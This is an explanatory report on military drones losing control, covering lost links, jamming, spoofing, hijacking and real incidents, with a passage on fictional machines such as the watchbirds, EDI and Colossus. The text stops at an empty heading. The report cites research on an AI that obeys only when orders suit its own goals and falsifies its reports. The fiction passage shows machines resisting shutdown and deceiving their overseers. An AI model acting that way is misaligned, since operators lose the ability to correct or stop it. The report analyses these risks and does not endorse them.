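# Seizure of a military drone by a distant artificial intelligence, and whether the operator can take it back

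## How a military drone is controlled

A military drone is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, which a person directs from nearby or from as far away as another continent. That person controls the drone only as long as their orders reach it and it acts on them. A distant attacker could make it act on other orders instead. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service or, as in much science fiction, a hostile artificial intelligence. Whether the operator can regain control depends largely on what has failed. From the ground, a drone that has only lost its radio link can look much like one that an enemy has seized, but the remedies for a lost link don't work against a seizure.

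### The parts

Penn State's *Lesson 2*, from a course on unmanned aircraft, describes the aircraft as one part of a system that also includes the people who run it, the payload (cameras and whatever else it carries), a control element on the ground, and a data link. Military versions add weapons.

The aircraft has several parts that can fail separately. The airframe is the wings, engine and control surfaces. The autopilot is a computer that reads motion sensors and moves the control surfaces many times a second to hold a heading, height and speed. The mission software directs the autopilot. It determines where to fly next, where to point the camera, what to do if orders stop arriving and, on newer aircraft, which shapes in the picture are probably targets. A navigation receiver uses satellite signals to give the autopilot the aircraft's position. The weapon release arms and launches missiles.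 On the ground, the control station has the screens, stick and throttle. The command link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to the drone and reports back to the station.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". That definition would include someone who had stolen control of a drone. Because the question here is who may take a drone back, "operator" in this report means the person with authority to direct the drone and to stop it.

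The person controlling a large drone changes during the flight. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission*, an account from a US Air Force drone wing, describes how a launch crew near the runway takes an MQ-1B Predator or MQ-9 Reaper up over a direct radio link, switches on its satellite terminal, and hands it to a second crew in the United States. The second crew (a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator) flies the mission in shifts and hands the aircraft back for landing. A Reaper is therefore designed to stop taking commands from one control station and start taking them from another thousands of kilometres away. Common standards widen the range of stations that could in principle control a drone. The U.S. Army (2026), for example, maintains interface profiles for drone data links, networks and command protocols. An aircraft that can take commands from more than one station needs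 authentication, a check that the station sending them is entitled to do so.

### One order, out and back

When the operator moves the stick to the left, the control station turns the movement into a message and sends it through ground networks to a satellite dish. The dish transmits the message to a satellite, which relays it to the aircraft. The aircraft's receiver checks that the message is genuine, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the aircraft banks. Its sensors record the new attitude and its camera shows a tilted horizon. The sensor readings and video return by the same path to the operator's screen.

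Part of the delay comes from the distance the signal must travel. A geostationary satellite, one that stays above the same point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 kilometres. A signal sent up and back down travels at least 71,600 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. No engineering can shorten this for a geostationary satellite. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives the one-way delay in practice as 0.25 to 1.0 seconds. Since the outbound and return delays add up, the operator sees the result of an order between half a second and two seconds after giving it. By one account, the delay used to be longer. *A Division of Labor*, an old Air & Space Forces Magazine item on the Predator, cites a squadron commander who put the satellite delay at six seconds. Distance explains very little of that delay, so the rest must have come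 from equipment and networks along the way.

Thirtyacre also measured how delay affects a pilot. He put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights, with six settings of round-trip delay including none, and scored each fight by the pilot's position, from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to +1 (directly behind). In the high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered scores by 0.406 points, enough to turn an even contest into a probable defeat. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and from 0.75 seconds upward they also struggled to manage their speed because the throttle lagged too. The effect was uneven, since high-speed scores hardly differed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. The numbers do not carry over to ordinary missions, because a dogfight is about the hardest test for a pilot, and circling a Reaper over a road is far easier.

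Because of the satellite's time delay, crews use a direct radio link for manual take-off and landing, according to Munguia in *SLR*, another Air Force account. The newer method leaves both to the autopilot while a distant crew supervises by satellite, ready to "intervene immediately" if something looks wrong, although their commands are still subject to the delay. A crew in the United States launched and recovered MQ-9s in Kuwait this way on 18 July 2023, according to Garden (2023) in *MQ-9 Satellite Launch & Recover*. Satellites in low orbit shorten the distance the signal travels, and SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports the manufacturer's statement that a December 2022 test showed significantly less delay.

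Automatic landing shows how engineers generally respond when orders arrive late: they move quick decisions onto the aircraft, leaving the operator mostly to watch and, if necessary, override. An override is an order, such as an order to stop, that takes precedence over whatever the drone is doing. Unless engineers have built a separate path for it, an override travels over the same command link as every other order, with the same delay, and the drone checks it in the same way.

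### Control as a loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method from safety engineering that analyzes accidents by treating any system as a set of control loops. In a drone's control loop, the operator (the controller) sends an order (the control action) through the command link and onboard controls (the actuator) to the aircraft (the controlled process), and the instruments and camera (the sensors) return feedback. The controller also has a process model, a set of beliefs about what the process is doing, and an operator whose beliefs are wrong can wreck the aircraft even when the link works perfectly.

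In this scheme, a control action is unsafe if the controller omits it when it is needed, gives it when it would cause harm, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. An abort order that reaches the aircraft two seconds after the missile has left, for example, is correct but too late. Barrett and colleagues trace such failures to causes that include missing, false or late feedback and authentication problems.

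*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. It calls whoever sets the goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it a "system", which works by repeating a loop of three steps: sensing, decision-making and intervention. With a drone, the entity is the operator, or the command behind the operator, and the system is the aircraft, station, link and crew together. The system must also be able to respond strongly and quickly enough to the conditions it meets. The paper's example of a system that fails this test is a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. An operator with a two-second loop has a milder form of the same problem when facing onboard software that acts in a tenth of a second.

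Under Chin and colleagues' definition, an operator can lose control of a drone without anyone else gaining it, as when a drone loses its signal and flies into a hillside. Control is also always relative to a goal. They write it as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when the system s can reliably achieve the goal g. An operator may have "no" for *finish the patrol* and still have "yes" for *put the aircraft in the sea before it hurts anyone*. "Getting the drone back" could mean either, and an operator may still be able to stop a drone long after losing the ability to steer it.

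An operator controls a drone when an order reaches the aircraft, the aircraft acts on it, and an accurate report comes back in time for the next order.

### Levels of autonomy

Drones differ greatly in how much of that loop depends on the operator. In remote piloting, the operator steers, or at least gives the autopilot each new course, and chooses what to fire at. Under supervised autonomy, the drone can carry out the mission by itself while the operator watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the drone needs no human control after launch.

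The official US categories differ slightly because they are based on targeting rather than flying. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which explicitly includes systems that an operator supervises. A drone can therefore fly itself from take-off to landing and still count as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target. The 2012 version of the directive referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but still defines the operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

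Real machines straddle these lines. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* collects several cases:

- The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved.
- In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and press on after losing the pilot's signal.
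- The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises; its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each engagement.

The Altius is the most instructive of these. According to that account, it could do more than its users allow. Part of that limit comes from its design and part from procedure, which an intruder would not have to follow.

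US policy on human control is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was referring to current practice, not future systems. Just Security adds that a presidential memorandum has ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so its definitions may change.

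A remotely piloted drone that loses its control link has no pilot, and can only follow instructions programmed in advance for that situation. A fully autonomous drone carries on much as before, but its operator can no longer call it off.

### Four ways to lose a drone

An invented drone will make the differences easier to see. It is a propeller aircraft about the size of the Reaper, carries two missiles, and patrols a coast several thousand kilometres from its operator, who communicates with it through a geostationary satellite. Its onboard software recognises vehicles and boats in the camera picture and proposes some of them as targets. A rule requires the operator to approve each shot, but the software could technically fire without approval. The manufacturer sends new versions of the mission software over a network every few weeks. No such aircraft exists, but its features are all plausible.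 Software updates may well become more frequent, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026.

One afternoon the example drone stops doing what its operator wants. There are four broad possibilities.

A drone's link is lost when orders no longer reach the drone or its reports no longer reach the operator. The cause may be a broken part, bad weather or jamming, which is deliberate interference that stops the receiver from using the signal. Typically the operator sees a frozen picture and a clock counting up from the last message. Meanwhile, the drone switches to its lost-link behaviour, a preprogrammed routine such as circling or flying home. More alarmingly, if only the half of the link that carries orders fails, the operator still receives live pictures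 from a drone that doesn't respond to orders.

A deceived drone still obeys its operator but acts on false information about the world. The usual method is spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, such as one that gives the wrong position. The operator's screen may look normal, with the map showing the aircraft on its route and the drone acknowledging every order. The only clue might be a camera view of a coastline that does not match the map.

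In the strict sense, a drone is hijacked when it carries out an outsider's orders, which takes more than stopping or misleading it. At best for the operator, the aircraft visibly makes purposeful turns that nobody at the station ordered and fails to respond to the station's own orders. An outsider who also controls the drone's reports could show the operator an ordinary patrol that is not taking place.

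An order can reach the drone and pass the authentication check without the drone's own software carrying it out. The link works and the drone's reports may be true, but the aircraft carries on as before. A programming error or a badly chosen priority could cause this. Barrett and colleagues add the case of an AI with goals of its own, which complies with an order only when the order does not conflict with those goals, and which might also falsify its reports.

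Official lists of possible failures include similar problems but don't group them this way. The 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists communications degradation, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure.

The operator cannot always tell the four causes apart. Live video from an aircraft that will not turn is equally consistent with a link that has failed in one direction, a hijacking and a software fault. The causes can also overlap. If an outsider slips altered code into one of the example drone's network updates, the outsider needs no connection to the aircraft on the day, and there is no foreign signal to detect or block. This is a hijacking, but to the operator it looks as if the drone's own software will not give up control.

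## The hostile Intelligence in fiction

For more than seventy years, writers have imagined people losing control of armed machines, mostly in two plots. In one, an outside mind operates the machine from a distance. In the other, the machine turns on its owners by itself. The characters who fail in these stories often choose a remedy that suits the other plot.

### Machines that turn by themselves

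In Robert Sheckley's short story *Watchbird* (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, February 1953; reissued by Project Gutenberg, 2009), seven companies build flying robots to prevent murder. A watchbird senses the brain waves and glandular changes that come before a killing and knocks the attacker down with an electric shock. Some killers show no such signs, so these sensors alone would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the makers add learning circuits that let each bird work out new definitions of murder and pass them to all the others.

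The watchbirds start with a definition that covers any violence "stopping the functions of a living organism". They soon attack a slaughterhouse worker, then the warden at an execution, then a farmer whipping his horse. A patient dies because a watchbird prevents the surgeon from making an incision. By the end, a driver can't switch off his engine because a running car counts as alive.

The government orders a temporary shutdown, but the makers can't carry it out quickly because the birds have no central control. Engineers can switch them off only at the factory, one at a time, when each bird comes in for its weekly check. One company has shut down about a quarter of its birds when the rest stop coming, because they have learned from the first shutdowns that a watchbird can cease to function, and by their definition switching one off is murder. They still have a built-in order to return for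 repairs, but the order to preserve life outranks it. When an engineer tries to switch one off anyway, the bird knocks him unconscious.

Sheckley gives the birds no malice and says they have no consciousness. One manufacturer, Gelsen, protests that they have no sense of self-preservation, and he is right about what his engineers built. The birds resist shutdown because of the goal they were given and a definition that grew too wide. The override fails partly because it is slow. Each time a bird is switched off, the others learn what switching off means, while most of them are still in the air.

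The remaining remedies are to let the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year without repairs, or to destroy them. Gelsen proposes to wait, but farmers can no longer plough or harvest and famine has begun, so the government builds Hawks, which are faster, armoured robots that hunt watchbirds. To save time, the makers leave out any circuit that would restrict what a Hawk may attack. They also leave out remote control, so the Hawks can't be recalled either. The Hawks bring down seventy-two birds one day and fifty the next, as the survivors learn to take cover. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that the world contains other living things to kill.

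The film *Stealth* (2005) gives the rebellious machine a personality. Its drone, EDI, is a US Navy aircraft that flies alongside three human pilots to learn from them. After lightning strikes it, an inspection finds that EDI is learning faster and starting to develop an ego and an ethical code. The officer in charge, Captain Cummings, refuses to take it offline. Later the pilots call off an attack on stolen nuclear warheads in Tajikistan because the fallout would kill civilians. EDI attacks anyway, refuses to return to base, and sets off to carry out a twenty-year-old plan to attack Russia. Like the imaginary drone in a 2023 US Air Force thought experiment, EDI has no foreign controller.

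The pilots try to shoot EDI down, but one dies in the attempt and another has to eject over North Korea. Lieutenant Gannon finally succeeds by talking to the drone, agreeing a truce with it when both aircraft are damaged over Russia. EDI later expresses regret and destroys itself to save him and a fellow pilot. The plot depends on a disobedient weapon having enough of a mind for someone to reason with. Cummings had an easier chance to stop the drone after the inspection, but he left it in service. Gannon had also set EDI a poor example by disobeying an order to let the drone make an attack and carrying out the attack himself.

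In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government deliberately gives up the override when it hands its nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. In the novel, the handover is meant to be irreversible because the president's advisers expect the world to be safer with an unemotional machine that nobody can interfere with. The film adds a dedicated nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The protections against enemy saboteurs also keep out Charles Forbin, the computer's designer.

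Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a connection to it. The two computers are soon exchanging information faster than anyone can follow. The American and Soviet leaders, fearing for their secrets, cut the connection. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the connection. In the film, programmers later try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program during routine maintenance, but the attempt fails and Colossus has them executed.

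Forbin's last plan is to leave the computer alone but secretly disable its missiles during maintenance. Colossus watches him constantly, so his colleague Cleo Markham poses as his lover to get them some privacy, which gives him a way to communicate with his other colleagues. Colossus grants the privacy but still detects the tampering. In the film it detonates two missiles where they stand, and in the novel it sets off a sabotaged warhead and sends a Soviet missile to Los Angeles. Colossus is stopped in a sequel by Jones, but only with the help of Martians, who have come for half of the Earth's oxygen.

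### Machines worked from outside

The closest match to a distant Intelligence commanding robots is the 1967 *Doctor Who* serial *The Abominable Snowmen*, set in Tibet in 1935. Its writers wanted robots disguised as Yeti, the ape-like creatures of Himalayan legend. They decided that the robots probably wouldn't be sentient and would need someone to control them, so they invented the Great Intelligence, a villain with no body.

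The Intelligence has possessed Padmasambhava, the immortal master of a monastery. He moves model Yeti around a board, and the robot Yeti on the mountain copy the moves. Each robot has a metal sphere in its chest and does nothing without it. The Intelligence did not take these robots from another operator, because no one else had ever controlled them. Padmasambhava and some of the monks helped to build them for the Intelligence, which later broke its promise to stay in its cave.

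The other monks know none of this and must first find out what they are fighting. According to the transcript in TARDIS Guide's *The Abominable Snowmen*, they first think that real Yeti, normally shy, have turned savage. Their chief warrior, Khrisong, guesses correctly that somebody is behind the change, but he suspects the Doctor, the series' time-travelling hero, who has just arrived. Khrisong ties him to the gate to see whether the Yeti come to rescue him. The Doctor points out that whatever has been killing the monks might kill him too, whether or not he is guilty. Meanwhile, the orders are coming from Padmasambhava, the most trusted person in the monastery. He later tells the abbot to open the gates, and the abbot obeys, so the intruder acting through Padmasambhava uses the monastery's own chain of command to let the Yeti in.

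The Doctor's remedy is to remove the sphere, which helps only for as long as someone can keep it away from the robot. In a scene from the fourth episode, quoted on IMDb's page for *The Abominable Snowmen*, he finds a motionless Yeti and judges that it is "either switched off or not receiving". He can't tell which from the outside, and his companion Jamie worries that touching it will switch it on. The Doctor disables it by taking out the control unit with a screwdriver. The monks had already captured another Yeti whose sphere was missing, but that robot escaped once the sphere was back in its chest.

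At the end of the story, Jamie smashes the control pyramid in the cave and stops the Intelligence's plan, according to Tardis Wiki's *Robot Yeti*. Padmasambhava dies as the Intelligence leaves him, but the Intelligence survives and appears in a sequel the next year.

That sequel, *The Web of Fear* (1968), comes nearer to a true seizure because its robot has an owner. In the transcript at TARDIS Guide, a collector named Silverstein has kept an inert Yeti in his museum for thirty years. Travers, the explorer who sold it to him, begs to have it back because he has reactivated a control sphere, which has since disappeared. Silverstein thinks this is a trick to get the exhibit back cheaply. Even Travers's daughter thinks the robot is safe, because it can't work without a control unit. The robot itself has not changed, so Silverstein can't tell by looking at it that a working sphere is now loose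 somewhere outside the museum.

### Why the two plots need different remedies

In Chin and colleagues' terms, when an outsider seizes a machine, the entity that sets the goal changes, but the machine still follows orders. The rightful operator has to block the outsider's orders, or make the machine reject them, and then get it to accept the operator's own orders again. A self-willed machine has no outsider's orders to block, so the operator has to change its goal, take away its means of pursuing that goal, or destroy the machine.

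A remedy for a machine controlled from a distance can be useless or dangerous when applied to one acting on its own, and the reverse is also true. Removing a Yeti's receiver stops it, but if the Navy removed EDI's, EDI would continue towards Russia and nobody could call it back. Sheckley's engineer hopes to fix the watchbirds with a circuit that narrows their definition of murder. Such a circuit would not help the monks, because the Yeti attacking them have no definitions to correct.

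*Colossus* contains the most damaging mistake of this sort. The two governments see their computers talking to a foreign machine, treat the connection as the danger, and cut it, which would be sensible if the computers were being hijacked. But Colossus wants the connection for its own reasons and already has the missiles, so cutting the cable only gives it a grievance. The mistake is easy to understand, because the two computers later merge, and by then an American general could no longer tell whether an enemy system had captured his computer or his computer had gained an ally.

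Cutting off every outside signal only partly helps to tell the plots apart. If the example drone's strange behaviour stops, somebody was probably steering it. If it continues, the drone could be self-willed or could have received a corrupted software update, so the operator still doesn't know whether the machine's designers or an intruder put the cause there.

A story in which a distant, hostile AI seizes a military drone combines both plots. The AI may be self-willed, in which case its builder has Forbin's problem. The drone's operator has the Doctor's problem, which is smaller. The Doctor only has to break the Great Intelligence's hold on the robots, without destroying the Intelligence or changing its mind.

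### What the stories take for granted

Fiction can leave engineering vague, and these works contradict one another where they are specific. *The Abominable Snowmen* depends on remote control, for instance, while the makers of the Hawks reject remote control as too slow. Their assumptions are still useful as a list of things to ask about a real drone:

- The Yeti copy the models on Padmasambhava's board with no delay that matters to the plot. How soon would a distant controller's orders reach a drone, and how well could anyone steer it with reports that arrive late?
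- A Yeti with its sphere in place is entirely the Intelligence's. If an outsider gets a drone to accept one false order, does the outsider also gain the rest of the machine, including its weapons? Can the operator's own orders still get through?
- One smashed pyramid is enough to defeat the Intelligence. Does a real drone have any single part or signal that would stop it, could the operator reach it during a flight, and what would several tonnes of aircraft do next?
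- Colossus notices every attempt to disarm it. Can the software on a drone detect that someone is preparing to switch it off, and would it act on that?
- Khrisong suspects the wrong man while the orders come from his own superior. What evidence would show an operator where a drone's orders are coming from, and how would the drone recognise someone who has the right credentials and the wrong loyalties?
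- The watchbirds can fly for months after their last visit to the factory. How long could a stolen or disobedient drone continue without its owner's fuel, repairs and ammunition?
- A captured Yeti gets its sphere back, and in a scene after the credits of *Stealth* EDI's brain switches itself on again in the wreckage. Once an operator has stopped a drone, what keeps it stopped?

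## Losing the link

When a drone stops responding, its operator first has to guess whether it has shut down or is no longer receiving commands. Usually it is no longer receiving them. In that case, nobody has seized the aircraft, and it is following instructions that its programmers or crew gave it earlier.

A lost link is a simpler problem for the operator than a hijacking, because there is no intruder to shut out, but it can still be serious. A Reaper without a link is several tonnes of fuel and machinery, perhaps armed with missiles, and it will fly wherever its last instructions direct it.

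### Why a nearby jammer can beat a distant operator

The news agency UNIAN summarised an account of jamming by Maksym Teftul, who works on electronic warfare for the Ukrainian company TAF Industries. Small remotely piloted drones depend on two radio receivers. The one on the drone picks up the pilot's orders and satellite navigation signals, and the one on the pilot's console picks up the video. Blocking either the orders or the video stops the pilot from steering, because the pilot steers by the video. A receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is stronger than the background noise by some margin, and a jammer adds noise until that margin is gone.

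In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares the operator's signal to a song playing from a speaker. The crude way to jam it is to bring a bigger speaker. If the song is by Eminem, a subtler way is to play another rapper going at the same speed, so that the listener can't tell the two voices apart.

The bigger speaker has an advantage if it is also closer. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, a quarter of the power arrives. If the jammer and the control station have similar antennas and a clear path to the drone, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal is

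(jammer's power ÷ station's power) × (station's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a small drone is 10 kilometres from its operator, who has a 1-watt transmitter, and 2 kilometres from a jammer straight ahead. If the jammer also transmits at 1 watt, its signal reaches the drone 25 times as strong as the operator's, only because it is closer. Jammers usually have far more power, 50 watts or more according to UNIAN, and at 50 watts the jammer's signal would be 1,250 times as strong.

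The same calculation shows how the operator can get the drone back. If the drone turns round and flies to within 1 kilometre of the operator, it is 11 kilometres from the jammer, and the ratio falls to about 0.4. The operator's signal is then stronger than the jammer's, even though the jammer's output has not changed.

Distance favours the jammer when a drone is controlled by satellite. The satellite is some 35,800 kilometres up, so a jammer of equal power only 10 kilometres from the aircraft would have an advantage of nearly 13 million to one if the antennas were similar, as the formula assumes. Engineers who want to resist jamming design antennas that favour the satellite's signal. A drone such as the Reaper carries a dish that points at the satellite and picks up much less from other directions, including the ground, which removes much of the jammer's advantage.

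They can also change the frequency. According to The Kyiv Independent, pilots on both sides in Ukraine have moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which Secret's equipment can't detect or jam. His unit sometimes loses the ability overnight to bring down a type of drone, because Russian engineers have changed its design.

### Hold, return, land or continue

A drone that loses its link switches to its lost-link behaviour, which may be to hold its position, return, land, or continue the mission. On a Predator, the pilot has some say in this, but has to decide before knowing what the emergency will be. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator lost in 2017 explains that the pilot enters an emergency mission, which the aircraft should fly if its satellite link fails.

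An opponent who knows or can guess those orders can exploit them without access to the drone's software.

Turning back often restores the link for a drone with a short-range radio, as the arithmetic above suggests, but an enemy can exploit this behavior. Some Russian drones respond to jamming by flying back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit jams such a drone until it turns back, then stops jamming so that it resumes its course. The unit can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel. The drone's programmers could prevent this by programming it to return to base for good after the second interruption, but then two bursts of jamming would be enough to end the mission.

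A drone that holds its position is waiting for the link to come back. The jammer's crew can leave the jammer on, and the drone burns fuel and is an easy target while it waits. Holding only postpones the decision about what to do next, because the drone will crash if it is still holding when its fuel runs out.

Landing at once makes sense for a small drone over friendly ground, but landing in enemy territory gives the aircraft to the people who jammed it.

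If the drone continues, the jammer achieves none of these results, but the operator can't call the drone back while the jamming lasts. It may fly on towards a place that friendly troops have since occupied, or across a border.

To return or continue, the drone also needs an accurate position. Jamming can block satellite navigation signals as well as orders. Spoofing, which is deception rather than loss of the link, can give the drone a false position.

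Sometimes a lost-link procedure does harm with no enemy involved, because it suits one stage of a flight and the link fails in another. On 24 September 2020, an MQ-9A was rolling along the runway at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after landing when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second MQ-9A on the same radio frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the landing aircraft had rolled into the beam of the other unit's ground antenna, and with two signals on one frequency it could no longer receive data from its own station. It then followed its lost-link procedure, running the engine towards full power and trying to take off, which would have been a sensible way to climb away if it had already been in the air. The aircraft ran off the runway, and the loss came to about $42 million.

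The investigators found that the other unit had kept using the frequency after the airfield's frequency plan changed. The friendly unit's signal effectively jammed orders from the aircraft's own crew, but the published findings do not describe the aircraft as obeying the other unit. Jamming a drone operator's signal is much easier than taking control of the drone.

### Drones that went their own way

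Everything so far assumes that the lost-link behaviour works. In several American cases it did not, or nobody can say whether it did.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing over 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), from its base at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact. The Fire Scout was programmed to return to base, but it flew north-west for 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying of the return, "That did not happen as planned."

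Operators lost control of a Navy Fire Scout drone helicopter for about half an hour, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that the helicopter was flying at about 2,000 feet, some 40 miles from Washington, when the operators regained control. They did so by switching to another ground control station, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

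From the ground, this would have looked much like a hijacking, because the aircraft stopped responding to commands, did not follow its own return routine and headed for a capital city. The second ground station could restore control because the Fire Scout would still accept commands from a legitimate station once they reached it.

A year earlier, the US Air Force had shot down one of its own drones. On 13 September 2009, the operators of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost "positive control", which Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. According to the U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it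 down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside with no reported civilian injuries.

Leaked military documents gave a fuller account the next year. The New York Times reported on them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarises them. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram and destroyed the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute the operator regained control and deliberately steered the aircraft into the mountain.

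The official statement does not mention that recovery. If the leaked account is right, the link came back when the aircraft could no longer fly home but the operator could still point it at an empty hillside. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the operator had lost control with respect to getting the aircraft home but regained it with respect to where it came down. Neither account explains why the link failed. An Air Force spokesman declined to speculate, and the Air Force said it would convene a board to investigate.

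In the third case, on 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost contact with an RQ-7 Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance drone worth $1.5 million. They searched for it without success, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado*. Nine days later, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Evergreen, Colorado, with a wing missing. A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman said that the next job was to find out how the drone had got so far, according to CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado*.

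The Shadow's normal range is 77 miles, but Fortune (2017) reports that this one flew about 600 miles, partly at more than 12,000 feet to clear the mountains. The 77 miles probably describe how far the ground station can reach, not how far the fuel will last, so an aircraft may still have most of its flight ahead of it when it leaves the operator's range. Without reports from the aircraft, the Army had to guess where it was and search there. The guess was reasonable but wrong by several hundred miles. This mistaken belief is an example of the faulty process model that Barrett and colleagues warn about.

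Some drones never turn up. On 13 May 2009, a Predator lost its return link, the half of the connection that carries data from the aircraft to the ground. It didn't come back to its base in the war zone, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) records no wreckage or crash site.

The Predator of 2017 vanished in odder circumstances. On 4 September, about 16 hours into a mission, a new crew took over the controls and lost both video and command link within a minute of sitting down. The crew worked through the emergency checklist, and radar controllers and a fighter searched near the aircraft's last position and along its emergency route, but they could not locate it with certainty. Investigators found no problems with the weather, the cockpit or the maintenance, and the cockpit's data logs showed no malfunction. The board's president attributed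 the loss to a failed link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons". The timing of the crew change invites suspicion, but the investigators could not examine it further without the aircraft.

A Russian platoon commander with the call sign Zhora described a lost link that came back by itself. He told the state news agency TASS, in an account relayed by the Russian news site Mail.ru in 2026, that his crew had sent a Molniya-2 attack drone against a building in Ukraine's Sumy region. Ukrainian jamming cut the control link as the drone approached, and the drone flew on deep into Ukrainian territory. There, he said, the link suddenly returned, and the crew spotted a heavy armoured vehicle by its heat and destroyed it.

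No independent source has confirmed this account, and both the commander and the agency had reason to want a good story. It is possible in principle, because jamming weakens as the drone flies away from the jammer. But the drone was also getting farther from its operator, so the operator's signal should have been weakening too, unless it was relayed, for example by another aircraft. If the account is true, soldiers who jam a drone that keeps flying have not disarmed it, and an operator who has given up on a drone may suddenly regain control of a weapon.

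### Keeping the operator connected by cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio command link with a glass fibre, hardly thicker than a hair, that unspools behind the drone as it flies. Orders and video travel through the fibre as pulses of light, which radio interference does not affect. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use these drones.

A cable is a very good way to preserve the operator's override. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second. An outsider with a transmitter has no radio command receiver to attack, unless the makers fitted one as a backup.

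The spool of fibre adds weight, and the drone can go no farther than the length it carries, which is often ten or twenty kilometres. The fibre can also snag on a tree or break, and the drone then loses its link for good, since flying back towards the operator won't restore it. No one could run a cable to the example drone on its coastal patrol, thousands of kilometres away.

### Letting the drone finish alone

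The other answer is to make the aircraft less dependent on the link by moving decisions on board. Engineers automated landing to cope with signal delay, and jamming gives them a stronger reason to automate more.

In the most limited version, a person still chooses the target. The Kyiv Independent reports that some of Russia's Geran attack drones use a camera to steer through the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone's software can then follow it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's military intelligence has also found a system called Susanin on a recent Geran-4. Susanin compares the ground below with stored images so that the drone can keep to its route without satellite navigation.

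Here the pilot gives up only the chance to change the decision. If an ambulance stops beside the target after the link is lost, the software will still carry out the decision a person made before the ambulance arrived.

Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Centre for Naval Analyses, points out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone that finds its own targets would decide to strike based only on the data stored on it, which is a problem on a battlefield that changes quickly.

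Its designers also have to decide in advance what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it stops, the enemy can stop it by jamming. If it is built to continue, jamming won't stop it, but the operator can't stop it by radio either while the jamming lasts. A drone that doesn't need a link may still have a working receiver and be able to accept a recall order, but that order has to get through the same interference as any other. Jamming this kind of drone can therefore harm the defender, because it may leave the weapon unaffected while preventing the only person who could recall it from doing so.

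Designers can make the choice less stark, but they still have to make it. Before take-off, they can limit what the drone may attack, where and for how long. They can also set separate rules for flying and firing, so that if the example drone lost its link, it would continue its patrol but lock its missiles. That would keep a human in charge of every shot, but anyone with a good enough jammer could protect a target from the drone.

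### The Swedish test

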